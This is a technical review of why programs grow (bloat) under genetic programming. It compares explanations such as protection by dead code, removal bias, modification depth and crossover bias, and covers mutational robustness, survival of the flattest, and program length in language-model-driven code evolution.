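In *Fitness Causes Bloat* (1997), Langdon and Poli proposed that programs grow because there are more long programs than short ones at any given fitness. They tested this on the artificial ant problem, in which programs steer an ant along a trail of food on a grid.

The number of possible programs rises very quickly with size. With the four arithmetic operations as functions, and x and 1 as the only tips, there are 2 possible trees with one node, 16 with three, 256 with five, 5,120 with seven, and about 2.75 million with eleven. Many of the larger trees compute the same thing as a smaller one. Above a certain size, the fraction of programs that compute any particular function becomes nearly constant. Poli and colleagues illustrate this with circuits built from a single type of logic gate, and cite proofs for tree-like expressions without side effects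 and for machine code without loops. If the fraction stays constant as the total grows, the number of programs with a given fitness grows in proportion to the total.

Among programs that perform equally well, more are long than short, so a search that moves among them at random will tend to drift toward longer programs. This matters little early in a run, when selection favors improvements. It matters more once improvements are rare, because most surviving offspring then do exactly as well as their parents.

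On this account, a long program need not survive alteration better than a short one. Most of the extra code would still be introns, because that is what longer versions of a program usually contain, but the introns would be a by-product of growth.

The theory applies to any search over structures of variable length with an unchanging fitness function, including searches that use only mutation. It also predicts no growth when parents are chosen at random, because nothing then keeps the population at a given fitness. The experiments support this prediction, but they don't favor the theory over protection, because all six explanations, as Silva and Costa point out, depend on fitness affecting selection. Protecting code, for example, gives a program no advantage if programs that get worse are just as likely to be chosen as parents.

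### Removing a small branch is safer than removing a large one

Soule and Foster's explanation, removal bias, starts from an asymmetry in crossovers that don't change a program's output. The branch removed in such a crossover must lie entirely within dead code, which limits its size. The branch that replaces it will also be dead code, whatever its size.

The tree `x + 0*(x*x - 3*x)` shows the effect. Crossover can cut at any of its eleven nodes, removing that node and everything below it. At the seven nodes inside the brackets, the branches have 7, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 nodes, an average of 2.4. At the other four nodes, they have 11, 9, 1 and 1, an average of 5.5. The average over all eleven is 3.5, which is also the average size of the incoming branch if the whole population consists of such trees. A crossover inside the brackets therefore makes the program about 1.1 nodes longer on average,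 and a crossover elsewhere makes it about 2 nodes shorter. Over all eleven points these changes cancel, as the size equation requires. Selection then keeps the longer offspring, because they still work and many of the shorter ones do not.

Removal bias and protection both require dead code. Protection gives parents with more dead code an advantage because they lose fewer offspring, whereas removal bias would lengthen programs even if every parent had the same amount of dead code.

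Soule and Foster tried to distinguish the two explanations with a crossover that keeps an offspring only if it is strictly better than its parents, and otherwise keeps a parent. Programs then grew very little. This fits the protection hypothesis, because harmful crossovers no longer put the parent at a disadvantage. Soule then also accepted offspring that were only as good as their parents. Harmful crossovers were still no disadvantage, yet programs grew substantially, although less than with ordinary crossover. Some growth therefore had another cause that works through harmless changes.

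Luke, who later proposed a rival theory, objected that the strict rule copies so many parents unchanged that it may just slow evolution down. Mean fitness did improve more slowly under the strict rule than under the lenient one. But Silva and Costa note that it improved faster than with ordinary crossover, which produced far more growth, so slow evolution is unlikely to be the only reason programs grew less under the strict rule. A bigger limitation is that the lenient result fits Langdon and Poli's theory as well as removal bias. Both predict growth as long as equally good offspring survive.

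### Changes far from the root do less harm

Luke (2003), in *Modification Point Depth and Genome Growth in Genetic Programming*, argued that the main factor in program growth is how far from the root a change occurs. The root is the tree's top node, and its value is the program's output. The deeper the altered node, the less the offspring's fitness tends to differ from the parent's. A value from deep in the tree passes through many functions before reaching the root, and any of them can cancel part of a change. Langdon has studied this effect as information loss.

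Large trees benefit because more of their nodes are deep. A random change hits the root or one of its two children 20% of the time in a full binary tree of 15 nodes, but 2.4% of the time in one of 127 nodes. Large parents should therefore have more offspring that are nearly as good as they are. Cutting at a deep node also removes a small branch, so the bias that Soule and Foster described can arise even in a tree with no dead code.

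Luke's theory contradicts the claim that introns cause bloat, but it still relies on shielding in the broad sense. According to the theory, large trees spread because their shape makes random changes less harmful, and code that affects the output can provide this protection. Streeter, another GP researcher, similarly linked growth to a measure of resilience that depends directly on tree size.

### Crossover keeps making tiny programs

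The most recent of the six theories, crossover bias, comes from Poli, Dignum and colleagues. Crossover changes the distribution of tree sizes but not the mean size. After many rounds of crossover without selection, there are many tiny trees and a few very large ones.

Dignum and Poli (2008), in *Crossover, Sampling, Bloat and the Harmful Effects of Size Limits*, give a formula for the result. When every function takes two arguments, the proportion of trees with n functions approaches

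(1 − 2p) × C(2n + 1, n) × (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹ × pⁿ

Here C(2n + 1, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n + 1, and p depends on the mean size. A mean of 15 nodes gives p ≈ 0.358. About 18% of the trees then have a single node, and almost half have seven nodes or fewer. Simulations with 100,000 programs and 500 generations matched the formula closely.

Few practical problems have a one-node solution, so selection rejects the tiny programs, which raises the mean size. The next round of crossover then makes more tiny programs. If selection removed only the one-node trees from this distribution, the mean would rise from 15 to about 18 nodes. At a mean of 101 nodes, only about 6% of the trees would have one node, but removing them would raise the mean by about 6 nodes. These figures assume that crossover has had time to produce the full distribution, which would take more than one generation.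 Even so, growth could continue this way in programs that are already large.

This mechanism does not require dead code, nor does it require large programs to survive changes better than medium-sized ones. Dignum and Poli demonstrated it by giving every program the same fitness, then stopping a program from reproducing if the same program had already appeared too often. Tiny programs repeat more often than large ones because fewer distinct tiny programs exist. Average size increased, and it increased faster when the rule was stricter. Rejecting small programs is therefore enough to cause growth, although the experiment does not show how much of the growth in an ordinary run comes from it.

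Dignum and Poli also used the theory to predict, surprisingly, that a cap on program size would speed up growth at first. They expected this because a cap made tiny programs even more common when every program was equally fit. In averages over 100 runs on a logic problem with ordinary selection, the most common program size was indeed larger under tighter caps for the first 10 to 15 generations.

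A size cap can also accidentally shield programs from modification. Many systems replace an oversized offspring with an unchanged copy of one of its parents. Poli and colleagues warn that programs close to the cap produce oversized offspring more often, so the system copies them unchanged more often and they fill the population. This probably matters most once programs approach the cap, so it is a less likely explanation for the early growth.

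Programs got longer in Stevenson's simulation of foraging agents, which had mutation but no crossover, so crossover bias cannot explain their growth.

### Predictions that separate the theories

Most of these theories predict similar results for ordinary runs, so the useful experiments change the conditions. Two especially informative changes are adding mutations that alter single nodes without changing program size, and preventing crossover from cutting inside code that can never affect the output.

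| Explanation | Add single-node mutations | Keep crossover out of dead code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protection by dead code | Faster growth | Less growth |
| More long programs than short | No clear reason for a change | Growth continues |
| Removal bias in dead code | No clear reason for a change | Less growth |
| Modification depth | Faster growth | Growth continues |
| Crossover bias | No clear reason for a change | Growth continues |

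### Adding harmful mutations

*An Analysis of the Causes of Code Growth in Genetic Programming* (Soule and Heckendorn, 2002) compares protection, removal bias and Langdon and Poli's theory, which it calls drift. In one experiment, Soule and Heckendorn applied a fixed number of single-node mutations to each program, the condition under which Stevenson found that padding helps.

Suppose two programs each have 20 active nodes, but one has 25 nodes in total and the other has 200. If each program gets three mutations, the chance that at least one hits active code is about 99% for the smaller program and about 27% for the larger. So if the protection explanation is right, the mutations should speed up growth, even though they add no nodes themselves.

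Growth did speed up, which is good evidence that programs grow partly in response to harmful changes. Removal bias does not easily explain the speedup, since these mutations remove no branches. But the faster growth does not show that dead code was responsible. If Luke is right about depth, a large tree without dead code should also withstand single-node mutations better than a small one.

### Branch size and the damage from crossover

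Soule and Heckendorn's other experiment measured how the damage from a crossover varied with the sizes of the branches it removed and inserted. Removing a larger branch tended to do more harm, but the size of the inserted branch made much less difference.

Removal bias predicts this result. Among offspring that lose little, those that gain a lot are longer than their parents but no more likely to be damaged than those that gain little. Soule and Heckendorn also took the result as evidence against drift. If programs grew simply because long programs of a given fitness are more numerous, one might expect large insertions to be safer than small ones, but they were not.

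The evidence for removal bias is stronger than the evidence against drift. Langdon and Poli's theory concerns where a population ends up after many equally good replacements, and removal bias could be one of the ways it gets there. Silva and Costa similarly say that several of the explanations seem to refine or complement each other. The measurement shows that drift needs a mechanism like removal bias, because insertion size alone has little effect.

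Soule and Heckendorn also found that nodes near the root become effectively fixed in the very early generations. They considered this a serious disadvantage of tree programs, because evolution can then do little more than rearrange the lower branches.

The fixed nodes at the top of a tree can persist for many generations without being protected from change, because selection eliminates the programs in which they have changed. When crossover replaces a branch near the root, it replaces much of the program, and the offspring usually fails. Random changes also hit the top less often as the tree grows, so the surviving programs alone don't show whether changes missed those nodes or were fatal.

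### Preventing dead code from protecting anything

Luke tested the role of dead code by removing its benefits. The experiment treats two kinds of intron differently. Inviable code, like the bracket in `x + 0*(x*x - 3*x)`, can be altered without changing the program's output. Unoptimized code, like the bracket in `x + (3 - 3)`, can be deleted without changing the output, but altering it can change the output.

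In the procedure Silva and Costa describe, known as marking, the system identifies inviable code and does not let crossover cut inside it. Every crossover then hits code that can affect the output, however much inviable code the program contains. This changes the ratio of active to total code in the effective-fitness formula to 1, so adding inviable code no longer helps a program keep its offspring intact. Marking also disables the original form of removal bias, which depends on swapping branches inside inviable code.

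*Code Growth is Not Caused by Introns* (Luke, 2000) reports that tree growth increased even though the amount of inviable code fell significantly. Luke concluded that a rise in inviable code is an expected result of tree growth and does not cause it.

The drop in inviable code suggests that such code spreads more when crossover can reach it, whether through protection or removal bias. The trees kept growing, however, so they do not need inviable code to bloat. Unoptimized code took its place, and the simple protection argument does not apply to unoptimized code because altering it can change the output.

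It is less clear why growth should increase. Marking may make crossover more harmful, because crossover can no longer land where it has no effect. Soule and Heckendorn's added mutations also made changes more harmful, and growth increased there too. If large trees withstand changes to their working code better, as Luke's theory implies, both experiments would have increased the advantage of being large. Luke's result would then be evidence against protection by dead code but not against protection by size.

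Smith and Harries (1998), in *Code Growth, Explicitly Defined Introns, and Alternative Selection Schemes*, found that removing introns slows growth without ending it. The interventions differ, which can explain the apparent conflict with Luke's result. Removing introns takes away code as well as any protection it provided, so almost any theory would predict some slowing, whereas marking leaves the code in the program. More importantly, programs in both studies continued to grow when introns could not play their usual role.

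### Two causes in one simulation

Causes of growth can also operate together. Banzhaf and Langdon (2002) studied this with a simulation that leaves out program structure. As Poli and colleagues describe it, each individual has only a fitness, an amount of active code and an amount of inactive code. Fitness values come from a bell-shaped distribution, and mutation changes the two amounts of code without favoring growth or shrinkage.

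Banzhaf and Langdon derived predictions from two hypotheses, that fitness-based selection causes bloat and that neutral code protects programs. Both sets of predictions held in the simulation. The model has no branches or depth, so this behavior cannot depend on where in a tree the changes occur. Because both sets of predictions held, a run that shows signs of protection may also be growing for the reason Langdon and Poli gave.

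The model's simplicity makes it easy to interpret but limits what it can establish. Poli and colleagues caution that it is hard to verify whether everything in such a model has a counterpart in real GP runs, or whether the model captures all the behavior that matters for bloat. The model shows that two causes can work together, but not how much each contributes when programs have real structure.

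Brameier and Banzhaf (2003) compared the effects of different kinds of change in linear GP, where the protection hypothesis should be strongest. According to Silva and Costa, Brameier and Banzhaf identified neutral changes, which leave fitness unchanged, as the main cause of growth, rather than destructive ones. This is a problem for protection as the main explanation, because the advantage of protection depends on how much harm changes would otherwise do.

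Programs may grow partly because harmless insertions can outnumber harmless deletions. Suppose a list has 20 active instructions and 5 dead ones. Deleting a random instruction is harmless only one time in five, but inserting a new one is harmless anywhere in the list if it writes to a register that no later instruction reads. Dead code can therefore accumulate even if every program is equally exposed to damage. As the share of dead code rises, deletions become safer too, so this difference should shrink over time.

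### How much growth depends on protection

Protection against harmful changes probably explains part of the program growth in an ordinary run. Programs grow faster when extra mutations make changes more harmful, and they grow less when a parent replaces any offspring worse than itself. In Stevenson's simulation, this protection accounted for the spread of longer programs.

At least in trees, features other than dead code can also provide this advantage. Luke's marking experiment removed the benefit of inviable code and the trees grew even more, so the protection that matters in trees may come largely from their size and depth.

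The rest of bloat would occur even if all programs withstood change equally well. Harmless replacements tend to make programs longer, and selection against tiny programs raises the average length. Both processes let introns accumulate, and those introns then reduce the harm from later changes, whether or not that is why they spread. None of these experiments gives a general figure for protection's share of the growth, which probably varies with the way programs are stored, the operators that alter them and the stage of the run.

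## Programs in which changes have little effect

Luke's explanation of bloat relies on deep changes doing less harm than shallow ones, even in trees without dead code. Langdon's later work explains this without selection: computation discards information, and the effect of a change can be lost with it. Selection can then add to this robustness by favoring programs whose altered copies still work.

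### Why deep changes disappear

Adding two 32-bit numbers takes in up to 64 bits of information and outputs at most 32. A sum of 8, for example, could come from 3 and 5 or from 2 and 6. In *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2022) compares each function in a program tree to a funnel, wide at the inputs and narrow at the output.

A change deep in a program tree affects the program's output only if it changes the output of every function on the path to the root. Suppose a value changes from 3 to 4. If the next function multiplies it by zero, or only checks whether it is positive, that function's output stays the same, and so do the outputs of all the functions above it. Langdon calls this failed disruption propagation.

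Some functions never absorb a change of this kind. For example, adding 5 to a whole number passes on any change to that number in full, even though addition discards information about its inputs. Depth therefore reduces the effect of changes only if enough functions along the path can absorb them. If each level stops a quarter of the changes that reach it, 24% get through five levels and 0.3% get through twenty.

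Langdon measured this in programs that had to produce the first 20 Fibonacci numbers. The programs could add, subtract and multiply whole numbers. They could also call SRF, a function that looks up the program's own earlier answers and returns a default value if the requested position is invalid. Each of ten runs evolved a population of 50,000 programs, represented as trees, for 1,000 generations. Langdon took one tree from each run, and these ranged from 771 to 131,159 nodes.

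Langdon then disturbed the trees one node at a time while they ran, adding 1 to the node's value. With 487,186 nodes and 20 test cases, this made about 9.7 million disturbances. A second round replaced each value with a random 32-bit integer. On average, 99.7% of these large disturbances left the output unchanged.

In the smallest tree, adding 1 changed the output on at least one test case at 7.5% of the nodes, or about 58 of them. In a tree of 53,305 nodes, it did so at only 0.03%, or about 17. The number of sensitive nodes therefore did not grow in proportion to the tree. In most runs, nearly all of them lay within eight levels of the root. Each additional level stopped 18% to 28% of the disturbances, enough to reduce them a hundredfold over 14 to 23 levels.

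Replacing a value completely did hardly more damage than adding 1. Langdon examined the disturbances that stopped at the same node on all 20 test cases. A fifth of them stopped at a multiplication by zero, and the rest stopped at SRF, nearly always because it returned the same default value as before. Both operations absorb large changes as easily as small ones, which explains why the size of the change mattered so little.

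The figures therefore depend on the functions available. In a tree of whole-number additions and subtractions, adding 1 at any depth would change the output. With floating-point numbers, rounding can erase a change even in addition. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1000 + 0.00001 equals 1000, and so does 1000 + 0.00002. Langdon, Petke and Clark (2021), in *Dissipative Polynomials*, report that both large and small changes deep in such programs typically have no effect.

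Evolution had shaped all these trees, so they can't show by themselves that robustness arises without selection for it. Software written by people is better evidence. In *Deep Imperative Mutations have Less Impact*, Langdon and Clark (2025) made random changes to the source code of two large programs, an image-processing system and a circuit simulator. More than 53% of the altered versions of the image-processing system and 28% of those of the circuit simulator compiled and gave the same results as the original. Among faults that didn't trigger an error, most of those more than 30 nested function calls deep had no visible effect, even when they changed data or the order of execution. The programmers were presumably not trying to make their code survive random edits, so this robustness is probably a side effect of how programs work.

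### Sheltered code in very long runs

Information loss can occur without selection, but selection can favor programs that lose more information. Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, studied this by letting GP run long after it had solved the problem. In the task, the 6-multiplexer, a program receives six binary inputs and must use two of them to select which of the other four to output. Each population had 500 trees built from four logic functions, and crossover was the only source of change.

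In a typical run, generation 312 was the first in which every tree had a perfect score. One tree from generation 400 had 15,495 nodes, only 111 of which could affect the output. Those 111 nodes surrounded the root, and very similar ones were still there thousands of generations later.

Most of the protection came from branches that had become constant, meaning they gave the same output on all 64 test cases. A simple example is `x AND (NOT x)`, which is always false. A large branch can lose so much information that its output no longer depends on the inputs. Unlike a change inside `0*(...)`, a change inside a constant branch can make its output vary again, but this rarely happens.

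Over the next 500 generations, 99.6% of crossovers changed only code below a constant, and about 0.4% of the resulting offspring lost fitness. The remaining crossovers, about two per generation, reduced fitness around 40% of the time, a rate about a hundred times higher.

Spare copies of the solution, which could also have protected the programs, did not become common. Langdon calculated that about 60 of the 758,500 crossovers between generations 312 and 1828 should have inserted one whole tree into another. The resulting trees with several complete solutions did not spread, and for several thousand generations the average tree contained almost exactly one complete solution.

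The run also shows selection favoring protection. Once all the parents have perfect scores, the only differences in fitness come from offspring that crossover has damaged. Langdon examined 6,695 such offspring and found that the parent supplying the root was smaller than average in 90% of cases. Damaged offspring almost never reproduce, so small trees leave fewer descendants and the average size increases. The effective-fitness formula describes this advantage, although most of the protection came from constants rather than completely inert code.

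The formula alone gives no size at which growth should stop, but a finite population does. If each of N trees has S nodes, c of which work, crossover hits working code about N × c/S times per generation. When S is larger than N × c, this happens less than once per generation, so often no offspring fails, selection has nothing to act on, and tree size drifts up or down at random. With 500 trees and about 497 working nodes in each, the limit is around 250,000 nodes per tree.

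Langdon tested the idea in ten runs with 50 trees and up to 100,000 generations, expecting a limit of about 25,000 nodes. Some trees reached millions of nodes, but the average size repeatedly fell, and the median of this average across the runs was 42,507. The prediction was rough, partly because Langdon had to guess the amount of working code, but the falls in size support the idea that selection for protection fades once protection is nearly complete.

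### Populations on neutral networks

Programs can also become more robust without growing. Many genotypes may do a job equally well, and those connected by single mutations form a neutral network. *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen, 1999) shows how a population spreads over such a network.

In a simple example, the strings 0000, 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001 work equally well, and the other eleven strings of four binary digits are fatal. Each mutation flips one digit. Any mutation of 0000 gives a working string, but only one of the four possible mutations of 1000 does, the one that leads back to 0000.

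If the population were spread evenly over the five working strings, 40% of mutations would be harmless. But 0000 loses no offspring to mutation, so its share grows until it makes up a third of the working population and each of the other four strings makes up a sixth. Its share stops growing there because its mutants keep replenishing the other four. At these shares, half of all mutations are harmless.

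The general rule is that at equilibrium, a genotype's share is proportional to the combined share of its neighbors on the network. In symbols,

d × P(s) = sum of P(t) over all neighbors t of s

Here P(s) is the share of genotype s, and d is the average number of harmless mutations available to a member of the population. d is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each pair of genotypes one mutation apart and a 0 for every other pair. In the example, d is 2. If the population is large and descendants of damaged genotypes rarely return to the network, d depends only on the network's shape.

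The effect disappears in a very small population, because robust genotypes have an advantage only when they compete with less robust ones. If the population size times the mutation rate is far below 1, all members usually share one genotype, and the population moves as a whole when a harmless mutant happens to take over. A move from 0000 to 1000 is then as likely as a move back, so over time the population spends a fifth of its time at each string.

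Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the theory in simulations of RNA, a chain molecule whose sequence determines the shape it folds into. Their network consisted of 51,028 sequences of 18 bases that all fold into the same shape. Each sequence has 54 possible single mutations, and an average of 12.0 of these are harmless across the network. The theory predicts an average of 15.7 in a large population.

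In simulated populations of 10,000 molecules, the average number of possible harmless mutations per sequence approached 15.7, whether the population started from a sequence with 5 or one with 24. The average stayed near 12.0 when the population size times the mutation rate was below 1. All the sequences on the network copied themselves equally fast, so the difference must come from how many mutants survived. The simulations are therefore unusually clear evidence of robustness that evolved because it reduced the harm from mutations. The gain was moderate, however, since more than 70% of mutations were still harmful.

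Laboratory evolution gives similar results for proteins. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) applies the theory to experiments in which researchers repeatedly mutated a gene and kept the versions that still worked. It predicts that about 51% of single-letter mutations would be harmless in a large population, a higher share than the average over all working sequences.

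How robust a population can become also depends on how mutation moves between genotypes. If one mutation could turn any genotype into any other with equal probability, all genotypes would run the same risk of a fatal change. Altenberg's *Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (2015) gives an upper limit on robustness that reflects this. In its example with the 64 triplets of DNA letters, mutation must spoil at least about 0.7% of offspring. The minimum is only about 0.0016% in its example with 64 possible numbers of copies of a gene, because mutation changes copy number more gradually and a population can stay many steps away from fatal numbers.

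### Survival of the flattest

All genotypes on a neutral network are equally fit, but selection can also favor a robust type that is less fit if mutation is frequent enough. Wilke (2001) derives a simple condition for this in *Selection for Fitness vs. Selection for Robustness in RNA Secondary Structure Folding*.

Let w be the rate at which a type makes copies of itself, U the average number of mutations per copy, and v the share of mutations that are harmless. If mutations strike independently, a copy escapes harmful ones with probability exp(−U(1 − v)). If damaged copies leave no descendants, the type's growth rate is about

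w × exp(−U(1 − v))

This has the same form as effective fitness. Suppose a fast type has w = 10 and v = 0.2, and a robust type has w = 7 and v = 0.8.

| Mutations per copy (U) | Growth rate of fast type | Growth rate of robust type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 9.23 | 6.86 |
| 0.59 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 4.49 | 5.73 |

The fast type wins when mutations are rare, up to U = ln(10/7)/0.6, or about 0.59, where the two types tie. Above that, the robust type wins. If the growth rates are numbers of working offspring per generation and the two types start in equal numbers, then at U = 1 the robust type outnumbers the fast type 11 to 1 after ten generations.

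Wilke checked the theory with two RNA shapes, one that copied itself 10% faster and one that was more robust. In simulations with 1,000 molecules, the slower shape outcompeted the faster one once the error rate exceeded about 2% per base, or 1.2 mutations per copy. Even a single molecule of the slower shape sometimes took over a population of the faster one. Robustness can therefore spread from a rare mutant, which is how a new type normally starts.

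The best-known experiment used Avida, a software platform in which short programs copy themselves, occasionally make copying errors and compete for processor time. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), Wilke, Wang, Ofria and colleagues evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors. The environments were identical, but one population in each pair had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart.

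Wilke and colleagues let these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster program won at low rates, and in all 12 pairs the slower one won when the rate was high enough. They called this "survival of the flattest" because they pictured fitness as a landscape where the slower programs occupied lower but flatter peaks. On a flat peak, a small step in any direction reduces fitness only slightly.

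Wilke and colleagues made the test demanding by choosing pairs with a large difference in speed. According to the formula, a program that copies itself two-thirds as fast as its competitor can win at U = 2 only if its share of harmless mutations is at least 20 percentage points higher. The design also provides evidence about the cause of the robustness, because the two populations in each pair shared an ancestor and environment and differed only in their mutation rate.

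In *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005) repeated the competitions with the same 12 pairs. The programs had adapted for 1,000 generations at either 0.5 or 2 mutations per copy. The original competitions started with equal numbers of each program in a population of 3,600, and the outcome switched at between about 0.9 and 3.6 mutations per copy.

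Comas and colleagues noticed that Avida gives each program a random starting priority so that the programs don't all copy themselves at once. The original study used a single set of priorities for all the competitions of a given pair. With new priorities each time, the average switching point rose from 1.4 to 2.0. It was higher in eight pairs, the same in two and lower in one, and the last pair showed no clear pattern. The reversal therefore seems reliable, but the mutation rate at which it occurs is uncertain and often very high.

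Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, point out that a population's average fitness can rise even as its members copy themselves more slowly, because mutations damage fewer of them. Flat peaks can also have an advantage in evolution strategies, which search over lists of numbers by changing them at random.

### When selection favors fewer changes

So far the mutation rate has been fixed, and robustness has reduced the harm that mutations do. If a gene can alter the mutation rate, then by the same arithmetic, selection favors a lower rate. At U = 1, the fast type in the example grows at 4.49. A variant that makes half as many copying errors would grow at 6.70 and take over.

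Modifier genes affect the rate at which offspring differ from their parents. When a population is near a balance between selection and the production of new variation, a new modifier that lowers this rate tends to spread, and one that raises it tends to disappear. Population geneticists call this the reduction principle, and Altenberg, Liberman and Feldman proved a broad version of it in *Unified reduction principle for the evolution of mutation, migration, and recombination* (2017).

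The result rests on several assumptions:

- The population is so large that chance plays no part in which genes spread.
- Selection is constant. If the environment keeps changing, producing more variation can be an advantage.
- The population is already near the balance. Before that, a gene that causes more mutations can spread along with the improvements it produces.
- The modifier has no direct effect on fitness. Copying more accurately might take more time, for instance, and this could outweigh the benefit.
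- The modifier scales all changes of a given kind by the same factor. One that made some mutations rarer and others more common might behave differently.

Dead code resembles such a modifier, since it does not affect the output but makes changes to working code less likely. The principle therefore suggests that protection should spread mainly after a run stops improving, which is when dead code grew rapidly in Nordin and Banzhaf's experiment. The comparison is approximate, because GP populations are small and adding dead code also changes which pieces crossover exchanges. Altenberg's objection that crossover separates dead code from the code it protects also applies, since a modifier gains less when it is soon separated from the genes it has benefited.

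Lower mutation rates can also remove the advantage of robustness. If the mutation rate of both types in the example falls from 1 to 0.5, the fast type grows at 6.70 and the robust type at 6.33, so the fast type again outgrows the robust type. A population that can reduce the number of changes therefore has less need for structures that withstand them.

### Whether robustness blocks later adaptation

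A robust program has fewer damaged offspring, but also fewer that do anything new. In *Evolving Open Complexity* (2021), Langdon argues that this eventually nearly stops evolution in deep trees. If changes never affect the output, selection can't favor or eliminate them, and the search becomes a random walk.

Long runs suggest that improvement slows but does not stop completely. Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, evolved floating-point programs to match a polynomial. Across ten runs with 4,000 trees each, the number of generations in which the best error improved ranged from 389 to 3,583. Improvements became rarer but typically continued until near the end, when the largest trees had over 13 million nodes.

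In *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming*, Langdon and Banzhaf (2022) continued such experiments for up to a million generations and produced trees with more than two billion nodes and a depth of 20,000. They still saw improvements but concluded that the trees' depth limited these improvements. Robustness is probably not the only cause of the slowdown, because many of these programs were already extremely accurate and had little left to improve.

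Large programs that are not trees can keep improving. Langdon (2025), in *Open-Ended Evolution with Linear Genetic Programming*, evolved lists of up to 4 million instructions to predict a chaotic series of numbers. The runs lasted up to 100,000 generations and typically still produced hundreds of improvements in their later stages. This shows that size alone does not stop programs from improving, though the results can't be compared directly with those for trees because the task was different.

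Biologists have debated the same tension. In *Balancing Robustness and Evolvability* (2006), Lenski, Barrick and Ofria write that organisms must be robust enough to persist but still able to change when conditions do. Evolvability here means the chance that an alteration produces an improvement.

Wagner's *Robustness and evolvability: a paradox resolved* (2008) argues that robustness can help adaptation at the level of a population rather than an individual. For RNA, it distinguishes the robustness of a sequence from the robustness of a shape, which is high when the sequences that fold into that shape tend to keep it when mutated. A more robust sequence has fewer new shapes one mutation away, but a more robust shape gives a population access to more new shapes, because the population can spread over a large neutral network and reach different shapes from different sequences in it.

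Suppose each genotype has 100 possible mutations, of which 80 lead to new behaviors in a fragile genotype and 20 in a robust one. If the fragile population stays at a single genotype, it has 80 new behaviors within reach. If the robust population spreads over 50 genotypes that share none of their new behaviors, it has 1,000. But if all 50 genotypes lead to the same 20 behaviors, spreading out adds nothing, and the robust population has fewer new behaviors within reach than the fragile one.

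Draghi, Parsons and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation* (2010). Robustness can slow adaptation or speed it up, depending on the population size, the mutation rate and how the possible behaviors are connected. It can speed adaptation when each individual can reach only some of the possible behaviors by mutation, because a varied population can reach more of them.

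Code that does nothing meets this condition only if later changes can bring it into use. In a list of instructions, a single mutation can do this by connecting an unused calculation to the output, and different programs may have different unused calculations. In a very deep tree, the harmless variation mostly lies below many functions that keep it from affecting the output. Bringing it into use would take a change near the root or a crossover that moves the code there, and few crossovers in a tree of 100,000 nodes land near the root.

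As a remedy, Langdon proposes building large systems out of many shallow programs, with most of the code within 10 to 100 levels of the environment that tests it. Even this may be too deep for some functions, since in the integer experiments the effects of most individual changes became invisible beyond five to seven levels. Restricting crossover to code near the root would make more changes visible, but the code further down could then no longer adapt.

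Robustness can also help a population keep an improvement it has found. *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy* describes digital organisms whose genes affect their behavior indirectly. They became more robust when their genes interacted less and each gene affected fewer traits. This allowed populations to stay on a higher, narrower fitness peak that they would otherwise have lost to mutation. The study does not test whether this robustness would also help them find a higher peak.

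## What differs when changes are directed: edits by language models and gradient steps

Dead code protects a program because random changes often land on it, but changes guided by some knowledge of the program can avoid it. Program search with language models is a useful intermediate case because it keeps the selection step of genetic programming but gets its edits from a system that can read the code. Gradient descent is further from genetic programming because its changes are directed and it has no population.

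### Program search with language models

When a language model edits the programs in a search, it receives one that has scored well, usually with its score and any error messages, and writes a new version. The system runs and scores the new version and may keep it as a parent for later ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works this way. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to mathematics, describes its mutations as informed changes to the code, "not random character flips".

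Informed edits can still be repetitive. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a language model edit a short program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid edit, so there was no selection. They ran 150 of these chains, using 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. They then reduced each program to a skeleton that ignores details such as whether a turn is left or right. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons, while random mutation of the same starting programs produced about 143 per chain.

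The results depended heavily on the instruction and the model. The chains averaged 1.7 skeletons when the model was told to make a small mutation, and 140 when it was told to make exploratory modifications, which is about as many as random mutation produced. In a smaller comparison of seven models, one chain never left its first skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning turned on produced up to 225.

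A structure can survive hundreds of edits because the language model keeps writing it, even without dead code or selection. Gurkan and colleagues did not measure whether the programs grew.

### How much the programs grow

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) collects 121 runs of four such systems, using five language models, with 100 rounds of search per run. Six of the tasks were mathematical problems, such as packing circles, and ten came from programming contests. On the mathematical tasks, the median ratio of the length of the best program at the end of a run to that of the starting program was 1.33. On the contest tasks, where the starting programs were already long, the median was about 1.0.

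The code changed much more than these ratios suggest. About 30% of added lines were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five rounds before. This share rose during 118 of the 121 runs.

Pelleriti and colleagues did not test whether any code protected the programs. They measured length rather than dead code, and some of the growth on the mathematical tasks was probably useful, since scores improved too. A direct test would add dead code to a parent program, have a language model edit both versions many times, and compare how often the edits did damage. This test could adapt their replay method, in which they gave a model the original prompt ten more times for each of 36 improvements. The new programs nearly always ran, and typically reached 76% of the original score.

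Other studies found clearer signs of bloat. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Meta-SR*, used language models to evolve the procedure that picks parents in a GP system. They controlled bloat by asking the model for at most 30 lines and by penalizing longer programs when choosing survivors. The table compares runs with and without these controls, with the other settings the same.

| Model | Lines with controls | Lines without controls | Score with controls | Score without controls |
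| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 43 | 80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 50 | 124 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The extra code did not raise the score, so it counts as bloat. Each figure is the median of only three runs, but the difference in length is large for both models.

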